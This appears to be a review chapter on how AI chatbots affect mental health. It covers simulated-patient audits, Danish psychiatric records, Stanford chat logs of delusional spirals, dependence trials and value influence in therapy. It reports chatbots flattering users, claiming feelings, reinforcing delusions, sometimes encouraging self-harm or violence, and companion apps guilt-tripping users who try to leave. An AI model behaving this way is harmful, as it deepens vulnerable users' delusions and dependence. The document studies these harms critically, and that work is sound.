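Researchers could not ethically give a person in a manic episode a chatbot that might encourage the mania, but they can simulate the person. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (*Nature Medicine*, August 2026), Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues had one language model play a troubled user while another replied. Three psychiatrists wrote 30 user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and a deep fear of abandonment) with six aims, such as having a belief confirmed, getting help with a risky plan, or being told that an extreme mental state was admirable. The researchers ran each profile three times with each of nine models, producing 810 conversations. Another model graded every reply from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk.

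Replies were most concerning when the simulated user had psychosis or mania, and least concerning for OCD. They became more concerning as the conversations went on, especially quickly for psychosis and mania. Replies were less concerning when the researchers simulated psychologically healthy users with the same six aims, so the problem depended partly on the user's condition.

Average scores for concerning behaviour varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, 1.02, which is almost the lowest score possible. GPT-5 came next with 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Since Claude models had also played the users and graded the replies, the team tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 again with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.9, still the lowest. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

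The other models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced all six of theirs, and their leading public models are now GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 already had successors when the study came out. The scores are therefore a poor guide to the models a user would encounter today, but the finding that risk builds up over a conversation may well still hold for them.

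The scores also don't measure how often ordinary users receive such replies, because the model playing the user had instructions to provoke a failure and could end the conversation once it got one. The grading is uncertain too. When 27 clinicians rated 488 of the exchanges, their ratings correlated at 0.49 with the automatic grades. Two clinicians rating the same exchange agreed less, at 0.41, so the grader did about as well as a clinician would. The team also tested the models through developer interfaces, which lack the memory features and extra safety filters of the consumer products.

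Ten exchanges is long for this research, where many tests grade a single reply. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, objects that harmful episodes often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks, and that OpenAI has acknowledged its safeguards become less reliable in long conversations. Some of the harm may not show in the text. A person may stay up until four every morning with a chatbot that never writes anything objectionable, and lost sleep can precede a breakdown. Nor can anyone reliably judge a user's state from a transcript, because a calm person and a person close to a crisis can type the same sentence.

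### Patients' notes and chat logs

Diel and colleagues point out that most reports of severe harm come from people using general-purpose chatbots alone, a situation that trials of therapy products leave out. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist who had warned about chatbots and delusions in 2023, looked for such cases in the records of a whole regional psychiatric service. According to Petrova's *AI and mental health* (2026), Østergaard's team searched more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings such as "ChatJPT". They found 181 notes about 126 patients.

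Chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of these patients. Delusions had worsened in eleven. Six cases involved suicidal thoughts or questions about methods of self-harm, and five patients with eating disorders had used a chatbot to count calories obsessively. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in seemingly constructive ways, such as learning about their symptoms, having therapy-like conversations, or easing loneliness. Twenty had used them for practical tasks.

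Neither comparing 38 with 32 nor dividing 38 by 54,000 gives a rate of harm. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so a case entered the notes only if the patient brought it up and the clinician thought it worth recording. Clinicians are probably more likely to record a worsening delusion than a helpful chat about sleep. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that harmful cases became more frequent over time, and quotes Østergaard attributing part of the rise to growing awareness among staff. The researchers state that they have not shown causation, but the headline of Harrison Dupré's article, *Chatbot Use Can Cause Mental Illness to Get Worse, Research Finds*, omits that caution.

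Medical notes rarely record what the chatbot wrote. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford University, uses the complete texts of 4,761 conversations, supplied by 19 people who had come to harm or by their families. Some answered a public call and others came through a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o. One participant began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that it was a conscious version of one of the characters. Another tried to found a church, and one died by suicide while still exchanging messages with the chatbot.

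The researchers had an LLM label every message with 28 codes, then checked a sample by hand and agreed with its labels 78% of the time. In 37.5% of its messages, the chatbot ascribed great importance to the user or the user's ideas. It told one user, for example, that an idea was the kind that becomes intellectual property worth billions. In 21.2% of its messages, it implied that it was conscious or had feelings. When users mentioned suicide or self-harm, it discouraged self-harm or pointed them to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts, it discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in either 17% or 33% (the paper gives both figures).

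The study also reports that over 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, but it defines sycophancy broadly. One of its six codes for sycophancy is summarising what the user has just said to show understanding, which therapists do routinely. The claims of grand importance are a much better sign of trouble. But the study excluded logs that showed no delusions, so it has no comparison with people who used the same models and stayed well. A contented GPT-4o user may have received nearly as much flattery.

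### How agreement could strengthen a false belief

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) propose in *Technological folie à deux* that user and chatbot reinforce each other. A folie à deux is a delusion that two people share and sustain together. Suppose that Ines, the invented client with nightmares after a car crash, starts to suspect that the other driver hit her on purpose. She tells a general-purpose chatbot that she has twice seen a similar car outside her flat. The chatbot replies that her fear makes complete sense after what she has been through, and suggests that she write down number plates.

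To Ines, this reads like the opinion of a calm and knowledgeable outsider. She watches the street, sees more grey cars because she is now looking for them, and comes back three days later with a list. She now writes that the driver is following her, where before she wrote that she suspected him. The model generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, which now includes her list and its own earlier agreement, so the most likely continuation is more agreement, though no single reply need look alarming. If she opens a new conversation to get a second opinion, the chatbot's memory feature may carry over what she said before. Either way, she will describe the situation with more conviction than she did the first time.

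Dohnány and colleagues simulated this process 300 times with two copies of GPT-4o-mini, one playing a user with some degree of paranoia and the other a chatbot. In each simulation, the two models talked for ten turns about a worrying event at work. The more paranoid either side was, the more paranoid the other became. But both sides were language models instructed how to behave, so the simulations show only that the loop can arise between two models.

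Chatbots agree so readily partly because of how developers train them. After a model has learned to predict text, people score samples of its replies, and the developers adjust it to produce more of what scored well, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The scorers, like everyone else, prefer to hear that they are right, and they judge a reply before its consequences are clear. A reply that soothes Ines tonight can therefore score better than one that gently expresses doubt about the grey car, even if the doubt would do her more good. Training models to be more empathetic can have a similar effect. In an experiment that Dohnány and colleagues cite, it made models more likely to confirm users' mistaken beliefs and to promote conspiracy theories.

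Therapists want their clients to feel understood too, but a good one can accept Ines's fear without accepting her explanation of it. A CBT therapist might ask how many grey cars were parked in her street before the crash, or agree with her on a way to test her explanation. A psychologist quoted by Scientific American calls this the "gentle friction" of therapy. Moore and colleagues point to theories of psychosis in which unusual ideas are more likely to become delusions if other people simply validate them. The therapist would also see that Ines had not slept, and have a week between sessions to think about her case or ask a colleague.

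Chatbots can reply in this way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.02, which it could not have done by agreeing with its simulated users' delusions. Weilnhammer and colleagues also replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. The model's replies were less concerning than in the original version for at least the next five exchanges.

Agreement can also do harm when the chatbot is right. Someone with OCD who asks whether touching a door handle could have given them a fatal disease will get an accurate "no". They feel relieved for an hour, then the doubt returns and they ask again. Each answer rewards the asking, and the person never finds out that the doubt would have faded without one. Therapists who treat OCD therefore try to cut down on reassurance, and often ask relatives to do the same. Relatives also get tired of answering,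 whereas a chatbot keeps answering at any hour. PsyPost's *Unsupervised AI chatbot use may unintentionally reinforce psychiatric symptoms* describes researchers' concern that this constant availability keeps people stuck in their illness. Some of the Danish patients had used chatbots compulsively to relieve intrusive thoughts. In the test by Weilnhammer and colleagues, however, OCD and requests for reassurance got the lowest risk scores, possibly because the harm comes from repetition over weeks, which a ten-exchange conversation cannot reproduce.

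### Do chatbots cause the deterioration?

All the evidence from real use is open to the objection that people who are already getting worse turn to chatbots more. They sleep less and withdraw from friends, and a chatbot is available in the middle of the night. This could explain the link between distress and use in Hadar Shoval's Israeli survey even if chatbots had no effect on anyone.

If one in ten of the 54,000 Danish patients used a chatbot, and one in ten of those got worse at some point in nearly three years, 540 people would have done both by coincidence alone. The researchers reduced this problem by counting only patients whose notes suggested a link, but a delusion can be about ChatGPT without being caused by it. People with psychosis have long built the technology of their time into their beliefs. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 description of a patient's imaginary "influencing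 machine", with invisible wires running to the bed.

That machine, however, never replied. In the chat logs, chatbots added new material to users' beliefs, including claims of genius and, in one case, talk of retribution against the staff of an AI company. A friend who did this to someone in early psychosis would get part of the blame, even if the illness had started without them. Similarly, in the 2026 case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, clinicians counted the chatbot among several factors in the patient's decline, though they did not consider it the main cause of the psychosis.

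The objection also does not rule out harm, because both explanations can be true. Someone who feels worse may use a chatbot more and then get worse still because of it, as the feedback loop predicts. Experiments have established the chatbot's half of that loop. When Weilnhammer and colleagues rewrote a user's message to be calmer, the chatbot's reply was less concerning, and when they rewrote the chatbot's replies, the conversations that followed changed. The human half is much less certain. Dohnány and colleagues cite research in which biased AI systems of other kinds shifted people's judgements, but such a shift is much milder than a delusion. Chatbots probably make some people with psychosis or mania worse. For people with no such history, the evidence is mostly press stories and lawsuits, in which it is hard to know who was well beforehand.

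To settle the question, researchers would need to compare heavy chatbot users with people who had the same symptoms, and were getting worse at the same pace, when the heavy use began. Randomisation is the surest way to get such a comparison group. Kuta and colleagues showed that researchers can randomly assign people to ChatGPT or to no chatbot, but a trial large enough to measure deterioration would need several times as many participants. It is also hard to stop a control group from using something free. Morrin suggests supervised experiments that compare different settings of a chatbot, such as more and less sycophantic versions. These could include people who already use chatbots and measure how certain they are of a belief, whether they still consider evidence against it, and how they sleep. Such a trial would isolate the effect of sycophancy, but it could not show whether those people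 would be better off without a chatbot.

Psychosis is too rare for most trials to detect a change in it, and deliberately giving a flattering chatbot to people at high risk would be unethical. Morrin therefore also proposes linking patients' health records to chat logs they agree to donate. If researchers only compared heavy users with light ones, they still could not tell whether chatbot use made people worse or people used chatbots more because they were getting worse. Sudden changes to a model would allow a better comparison, because users do not choose when these happen. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it was too flattering. Suppose psychiatric emergencies among ChatGPT users rose after an update like that and fell again after its withdrawal, while those among other patients stayed level. The tendency of people in decline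 to use chatbots more could not explain that pattern.

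## Dependence on a therapist and on a chatbot

A counsellor can harm clients without worsening their symptoms if the clients come to need the counsellor for things they used to manage alone or with friends. Writers on psychotherapy have warned about this since at least the 1970s but have rarely measured it. Experiments on chatbots are already larger and better controlled than the research on therapists. They show that a few weeks of regular conversation can make people more attached to a chatbot and slightly less satisfied with human company. They do not show that people spend less time with their friends, and none followed people who talk to a chatbot for hours every night.

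### Attachment, reliance and dependence

Dependence is reliance on a counsellor that persists or grows while the client gets no better at coping alone or with other people's help. It differs from attachment, an emotional bond that can be strong in someone who copes well. It also differs from the reliance that many treatments need at first. A client who panics on buses may at first need the therapist to come along, which does no harm if the client later rides alone. Long-term need is the hardest to separate from dependence, because some disorders keep coming back and a person may need help with them for decades, as others need tablets for high blood pressure.

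Gerda, the first of three invented clients, has seen the same therapist every week for ten years, since her third episode of depression. She works, sees her friends and gets through the therapist's summer break without trouble. She is attached to her therapist and may have a long-term need, but she is not dependent, because she copes without the sessions when she has to. Read literally, though, the definition would probably count her as dependent, because she still relies on her therapist and her coping probably stopped improving years ago, when there was little left to improve. The definition makes sense only for people who still struggle to cope without the counsellor.

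Paul started therapy eighteen months ago, after a divorce. His mood has recovered, but he now puts off every decision, from a job offer to a birthday present, until he has talked it over with his therapist on Thursday. He used to make these decisions himself. Paul is dependent on his therapist, even though his symptom scores have improved and he would give the therapist the highest rating.

Nadia talks to a chatbot every night and has stopped calling her friends. Whether she is dependent depends on why she stopped, although she looks like the clearest case of the three. If she stopped because the chatbot is easier company, she is dependent, because she is losing the ability to cope with help from other people. If her friends had already moved away or tired of her troubles, the chatbot may be filling the gap they left. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed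 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, and for most of them the chatbot had filled a gap of this kind. One wished for a person to talk to and had nobody. Nadia could still become dependent later if having the chatbot kept her from looking for new friends.

Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the client coped before and checking again later. In most research on therapy, clients have answered questions only once.

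### How common dependence is in therapy

The Negative Effects Questionnaire lists 32 unwanted effects of treatment. Two of them concern dependence, one on the treatment and one on the therapist. Rozental, Kottorp and colleagues (2016), in *Negative Effects of Psychological Treatments*, gave the questionnaire to 653 people in Sweden. Of the respondents, 11.3% thought they had become dependent on the treatment and 10.4% on the therapist. Those who reported either effect rated it, on average, as moderately negative.

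Neither percentage is a good estimate for ordinary clients. Of the 653 people, 464 had responded to a newspaper article or radio programme about the negative effects of therapy, so they probably had more complaints than most. The other 189 had taken a self-help course on their phones, so they are an odd group to study for dependence on a therapist. Reports of dependence had almost no correlation with complaints about the quality of treatment (-0.09). This may be a more useful result than the percentages, because a clinic that only asks clients whether they are satisfied would not find out about a client like Paul.

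Other studies give very different rates. In the German random sample, Strauss and colleagues found that dependence on the therapist was uncommon, but that people who reported it usually blamed the treatment. *Negative Effects of a Multimodal Inpatient CBASP Program* reports that 45.2% of hospital patients with chronic or treatment-resistant depression felt dependent on their therapist. That study used a different questionnaire, and its patients were much more ill and lived in the hospital during therapy.

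A client's answer also depends on what they think "dependent" means. Geurtzen, Keijsers and colleagues (2018), in *Patients' care dependency in mental health care*, therefore asked 742 Dutch outpatients about particular thoughts and habits. Their final questionnaire has 18 items in three groups, which cover submissiveness (such as taking all one's decisions to the therapist), the need for contact (such as dreading the end of treatment), and the belief that nothing else could help.

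The team had also written items about closeness, such as feeling that the therapist really understands you. These correlated only weakly (0.24) with patients' own view of whether they were dependent, while the belief that nothing else could help correlated strongly (0.60). The researchers decided that closeness was part of a healthy relationship and dropped those items, so their data support separating attachment from dependence. The separation is imperfect, because one remaining item is about missing the therapist after treatment ends, and Gerda would surely agree with it.

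Patients with higher dependence scores had slightly worse symptoms (a correlation of 0.21), but they also had a better working relationship with their therapist (about 0.3), which usually predicts a good outcome. Geurtzen and colleagues measured everything at the same time, so they could not tell whether dependence kept people ill or illness made them more dependent on their therapists. Only about a quarter of the patients they contacted took part.

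Glanert, Sürig and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Care Dependency and Its Relation to Outcome (ICARE)*, gave 100 patients in an eight-week day programme for depression the same questionnaire every two weeks. Dependence fell on all three groups of items, by 0.33 to 0.70 standard deviations. It fell by similar amounts in a treatment that works closely with the relationship between patient and therapist and in one that puts little emphasis on it. Patients who saw no alternative to their treatment had slightly worse depression. Each extra point on the seven-point dependence scale went with 0.44 more points on a depression scale that runs to 27.

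This is the best evidence that reliance on a therapist normally fades as treatment works, but the study had no control group, and the programme was due to end after eight weeks regardless. Therapists often use a planned ending in this way, by agreeing on a number of sessions at the start or spacing out the last few, and by spending some of the remaining time on what the client will do when problems come back. The client then has to practise coping alone while help is still available. In Germany, health insurers also set a limit. Of the 139 people in the German sample who had finished therapy, 39.2% had used up the sessions their insurer would pay for, and in 24.2% of cases the therapist had proposed the ending.

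None of these studies compared clients who had a fixed ending with similar clients who did not, so the idea that endings prevent dependence rests mainly on clinical experience. Some endings may also come too early. An insurer's limit applies equally to Gerda and Paul, although only Paul needs to stop.

### Trials of everyday chatbot use

Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale*, point out that most scales for dependence on chatbots follow addiction questionnaires and combine different kinds of use into one score. Someone who uses a chatbot all day to work faster can score the same as someone who uses it because they are lonely. Tran and colleagues' scale separates reliance for tasks and decisions from reliance for company. But the part about company counts sharing details of one's private life, which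 is hard to avoid in any kind of counselling.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the first large trial. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice, which made nine groups. Participants earned $100, according to a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). On average, participants became slightly less lonely during the trial and also socialised slightly less. Every group used the chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether using it caused either change.

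Participants chose how long to talk. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged nearly 28. People who talked for longer were lonelier at the end, socialised less, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers allowed for their earlier scores. Although the trial was randomised, this result is only a correlation, because the researchers did not assign how long each person talked. If two people start the month equally lonely and one goes through a break-up in the second week, that person will probably end the month lonelier and talk to the chatbot more, even if the chatbot has no effect on her.

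The differences between the assigned groups were small and mixed. People who used a voice chatbot scored a little lower on dependence than those who used text. People assigned personal topics also scored a little lower than those who chose their own, but they were slightly lonelier. These comparisons are flawed because the researchers adjusted for daily use, which the expressive voice itself raised from 4.4 minutes with text to 6.2. Longer use went with more dependence, so the adjustment may hide part of the harm that an engaging voice does.

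### Making a chatbot warmer or more flattering

Later trials varied the chatbot's personality. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal calculations of Llama 3.1, an openly available model, to make five versions. The coldest was formal and impersonal, while the warmest joked, expressed feelings and tried to build a relationship. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional or political subjects, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations.

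In the first session, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. But people with the warmer versions were sadder each week when the conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this sadness grew. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the early stages of an addiction, when people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

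This pattern appeared in 23% of participants, but that figure means little by itself. The researchers sorted people into four groups by whether each of two sets of ratings rose or fell, and if the ratings had drifted at random, about a quarter of people might have landed in each group. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. The pattern appeared in one extra person for every 23 who talked to a warmer version of the chatbot instead of a colder one. It appeared in one extra person for every 11 who discussed emotional subjects with a warmer version, compared with people who discussed politics with a colder one.

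The subject of conversation also affected reliance more than the chatbot's personality did. Reliance meant wanting to take problems to the chatbot between sessions and acting on its suggestions. Warmth raised it by 2.7 points and emotional conversation by 8.6, and the effect of emotional conversation grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. AI counselling consists largely of emotional conversation, so making a chatbot more businesslike may reduce attachment without reducing reliance much.

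After a month, the warmer versions had made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or social contact. People who had discussed emotional subjects had slightly worse emotional health than people who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But those who had discussed emotional subjects were no worse off than a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once, so they may have missed a benefit rather than been harmed.

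Growing reliance with no gain in emotional or social health comes close to the definition of dependence. But the participants were ordinary members of the public, and many of them, like Gerda, may have had little room to improve. The trial also did not measure how well they coped when the chatbot was unavailable. Sadness at the end of a month of conversations is a sign of attachment, and sadness rose mostly in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose daily access.

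*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies on AI and human relationships. In the longest, 1,364 American adults either used no chatbot or had 12 conversations over three weeks with a version of GPT-4o that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. The conversations were about questionable personal choices, such as ending a friendship. People who used the agreeable version were less satisfied with their social lives afterwards than people who used the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with other people.

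People using the agreeable version also felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people around them. The gap was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group, and this seemed to account for some of the drop in satisfaction. The drop is small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The people without a chatbot answered questions only at the beginning and end, so it is unclear from the weekly figures whether the agreeable version lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it. The neutral version was unlike a normal product, because a second step removed any validating language from its replies. An ordinary chatbot probably falls between the two.

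Trials of companion apps, which are designed to act as a friend or partner, have not found much harm either. In a one-week study, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each daily session, but loneliness also fell over the week in the control group. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Guingrich and Graziano in which a companion chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. Four weeks after the trial ended, word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

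Studies of people who chose to use companion apps are more worrying. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being, and that less contact with other people explains the link. As with worsening symptoms, the cause may run the other way, with people turning to companions because their friendships are failing. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites a study in which one group of users, labelled "satisfied dependents", reported both less loneliness and more problematic use.

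Random assignment avoids this doubt about cause, but the trials cover only a few weeks of short conversations, and none assigned participants to anything like Nadia's routine. It is therefore uncertain whether years of heavy use make people dependent, and the lack of social withdrawal in three-week and four-week trials is only mildly reassuring.

### Why a chatbot may be harder to leave

Clients who have one hour of therapy a week have to manage without their therapist for the other 167. If they want advice on a decision, they have to wait until the next session, and sometimes they will have made the decision by then. With a chatbot, they could ask about a birthday present while standing in the shop. Constant availability removes the practice clients get at managing alone between sessions, but it also helps people through nights when no therapist would answer.

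One American in the study by Vecchione and colleagues could not pay $200 for therapy, while a chatbot subscription costs about $20 a month and many people use a free version. The lower price lets people who could never afford a therapist get some help, but it also removes a reason to ask whether they still need it. Geurtzen and colleagues treat the belief that nothing else could help as a central part of dependence, but for some of these people that belief may be correct.

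Another participant took complaints to the chatbot because friends and family also get tired of someone who always has a problem. Their fatigue can be useful, since a friend who has repeatedly heard about the same boyfriend may eventually suggest leaving him. Dohnány and colleagues add that a chatbot poses no risk of rejection and has no wishes for the user to consider. Socially anxious people may therefore come to prefer it and miss out on the practice with other people that would help them recover.

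An experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues gives this argument some support. They had 592 people discuss a personal problem with either an agreeable or a neutral chatbot, then imagine discussing it with someone close to them. Those who used the agreeable chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make the other person understand (0.18 standard deviations) and were more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26). But the experiment measured only expectations, and participants in the three-week trial did not withdraw from others.

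The evidence so far suggests that memory does not make a chatbot much harder to give up. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues clearly noticed when the model remembered them, but memory made little difference to their attachment. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt better understood as the weeks went on, although the chatbot started each conversation with no record of the last. A month of short chats may be too little for memory to matter. A user who has confided in the same chatbot for three years has more to lose by switching, because they would have to tell a new one the whole story again.

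Companies also have financial reasons to keep people talking, though these vary with how they make money. A company that sells advertising earns more the longer users stay. Under a flat subscription, each extra message adds computing costs and brings in no revenue, but the company still benefits from any habit strong enough to make the user renew.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites an audit in which five of six companion apps responded to a user's goodbye with manipulative messages. Some appealed to guilt or hinted at what the user would miss, and others role-played physically holding the user back. These messages kept people in the conversation for longer. Vecchione and colleagues argue that the design of general-purpose chatbots also puts engagement ahead of well-being, but they rely mainly on interviews with users, which cannot show what a company aims for.

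A company that trains its models on quick ratings can end up with such a product unintentionally. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warmer versions had their greatest advantage in the first conversation. A developer who relied on first impressions would choose a warm model over a colder one that people come to like more.

Therapists who charge by the hour also earn more from clients who stay, and Gerda's therapist may sincerely believe that she still needs to come. But therapists have limited hours, and one who isn't taking new patients could soon give Gerda's hour to someone else at the same fee. Vecchione and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 60% of American therapists were in that position. Professional codes also tell therapists to end treatment that no longer helps, and a supervisor or insurer may ask why a case is taking so long.

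This reply is weaker for a therapist with empty hours and no supervisor, who has much the same incentive as a company and a closer relationship with the client. But a company's caseload is never full, so every user who stays adds to its total, and it can test different wordings on thousands of people to find which ones keep them talking. A therapist who wanted to keep clients dependent would have to rely on instinct and work with one client at a time.

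### When the counsellor disappears

A therapist who is about to retire normally tells clients months ahead, talks with them about the loss and helps them find someone else. Companies can change or withdraw a chatbot much faster. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu the same day. Many users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend or the only one who listened to them. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days, then withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Given how many people use ChatGPT, that was probably hundreds of thousands of users.

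Woebot, one of the best-known chatbots built for mental health, closed on 30 June 2025 after about 1.5 million people had used it. Its founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting US Food and Drug Administration requirements. A company that seeks approval for a mental health product can therefore run out of money, while its former users can still turn to general-purpose chatbots that never applied for approval. Research on how Woebot's users fared afterwards is hard to find.

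There is more research on Replika, a companion app. *Irresponsible Counselors* summarises a study by Laestadius and colleagues in which users described intense loss and emotional harm after the company abruptly changed or ended their relationship with the chatbot. Laestadius and colleagues set out to examine harm from emotional dependence, so their study cannot show how many users felt this way or how long the feelings lasted. Grief also does not prove dependence, since people grieve for friends they could manage without.

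The trial by Kirk and colleagues ended more gently, after a fixed month. Participants could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. They were about twice as likely to do so as people who had talked to the chatbot only once. After the goodbye, 2% to 3.5% felt worse with most versions of the chatbot, but 15.8% did with the coldest version. A friendly farewell seems to do little harm after a month of short conversations, though this is weak evidence about people who have confided in a chatbot for years.

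Keeping an old model available is not always kinder. GPT-4o appeared often in Moore and colleagues' chat logs of people with delusions, and its tendency to flatter users may partly explain why some of them were so attached to it. A user like Nadia might be better off without such a model but still be in trouble on the night it disappears, because she no longer has any friends she would call.

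## How counsellors change clients' values and beliefs

Clients often finish psychotherapy with values closer to their therapist's than when they began. The studies behind this finding are small and open to doubt, but therapists can certainly change what clients value and believe, because some have done so with terrible results. Chatbots also have leanings when they give personal advice, and a single conversation with one can change how someone judges a quarrel. Whether chatbots are making their users' values more alike is much less certain.

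### Do clients adopt their therapist's values?

For *Changes in Some Moral Values Following Psychotherapy* (1955), the American psychologist David Rosenthal tested 12 patients' attitudes to sex, aggression and authority before and after treatment, and gave their therapists the same test. Patients with high ratings for improvement had moved towards their therapist's views, while those who had not improved tended to move away. Larry Beutler, who reviewed the later research in 1981 and again with a colleague in 1991, concluded that such convergence was common and usually went with improvement. Alan Tjeltveit, a psychologist who writes about ethics, preferred the term "value conversion", because "convergence" suggests that both people change, when in practice most of the change is in the client.

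Whether clients who adopt their therapist's values appear to improve more depends on who judges the improvement. In *Patient and Therapist Values in Psychotherapy* (1992), Timothy Kelly and Hans Strupp studied a few dozen pairs of patients and therapists. Therapists gave better ratings to patients who had taken on their values, but the patients' own ratings and those of independent clinicians did not show the same link. A therapist who thinks people should put their own needs first will see a client who starts doing so as getting better. Clients may often adopt their therapist's values, but this is a poor sign that treatment has worked.

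Some apparent convergence may also involve no influence from the therapist. Suppose therapists mostly score about 50 on a values questionnaire and a new client scores 80, partly because she filled it in during an unusually bad week. She will probably score closer to 50 next time whatever her therapist does. Recovery could have a similar effect, since people coming out of a depression often regain an interest in work and friends, and most therapists share that interest. To rule out these explanations, researchers would have to check whether clients move closer to their own therapist than to other therapists at the same clinic, but a study of 12 patients is too small for that.

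### What a non-directive therapist rewards

Carl Rogers, the American psychologist who founded client-centred therapy, believed that therapists should offer warmth and understanding whatever the client said, and let the client decide where the conversation went. He should therefore have been the therapist least likely to steer clients. Charles Truax, a former colleague, tested whether Rogers did so in *Reinforcement and Nonreinforcement in Rogerian Psychotherapy* (1966), using recordings of one of Rogers's long and successful cases.

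Raters scored excerpts for how warm, empathic and directive Rogers was, and for nine kinds of client behaviour. His warmth and empathy varied with five of the nine, which would not have happened if he had accepted everything the client said equally. For example, he responded more favourably when the client showed insight or talked in a style like his own. Four of these five behaviours changed during therapy in the direction Rogers had favoured, while three of the other four did not change.

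This is consistent with Rogers's warmth working as a reward, but it does not prove that it did. An improving client will probably show more insight anyway, and a therapist may respond warmly to that insight without causing it. The study also covers only one client, and Rogers rewarded ways of talking more than moral opinions. Still, the study makes it hard to believe that a therapist can be neutral just by not giving advice.

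### When influence becomes imposition

Allen Bergin, the psychologist who had noticed in the 1960s that outcomes varied more among treated people, turned to this problem in *Psychotherapy and Religious Values* (1980). He argued that therapists already worked from a set of values, mostly secular ones, and should say so openly. Bergin was religious himself, and he thought that clients could more easily disagree with values their therapist had stated than with values presented as science. Tjeltveit, in *The Ethics of Value Conversion in Psychotherapy* (1986), tried to separate acceptable influence from the unacceptable kind. Put together, their argument runs roughly like this:

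1. A therapist cannot be neutral, because choosing what to ask about and what counts as progress already involves values.
2. Treatment sometimes has to change a client's values.
3. The fact that a therapist influenced a client's values therefore does not show that the therapist did anything wrong.
4. What matters is whether the client agreed to the influence and whether the treatment needed it.

Paul, the client who takes every decision to his Thursday session, has a job offer in another city, and his father is ill. His therapist could ask what he would do if he only had himself to think about, which makes his father seem like an obstacle, or how he would feel about being far away when his father dies, which favours staying. A careful therapist might ask both, which is fairer but still leaves out, for example, what Paul's church expects of him. This example supports the first premise, but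 also shows that some therapists can be much more even-handed than others.

Treatment can hardly succeed if someone with anorexia still values thinness above health, or if a depressed perfectionist still thinks that a person who fails is worthless. Tjeltveit distinguished such values, which bear directly on mental health, from moral, religious and political ones, which a therapist usually should not try to change.

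The fourth premise is harder to apply than it sounds because clients cannot know at the start which of their values will shift. Afterwards they will judge the change by their new values, so they might approve even of successful indoctrination. Therapists can reduce this problem by asking for consent again whenever the goals change. Deciding what treatment requires also depends partly on values. A therapist who equates health with independence may regard Paul's sense of duty to his father as a symptom.

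Value imposition is influence that the client has not agreed to and that the treatment does not need. This definition works well for extreme cases, but it is less helpful when a client asks for something the treatment does not need. Some therapists say this happens when they try to change a client's sexual orientation.

### Efforts to change sexual orientation

Conversion therapy aims to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. The American Psychiatric Association stopped classifying homosexuality as a disorder in 1973, so such treatment has no illness to cure. A task force of the American Psychological Association reviewed the research in 2009 and concluded that efforts to change sexual orientation were unlikely to succeed and carried some risk of harm, though it found few rigorous studies.

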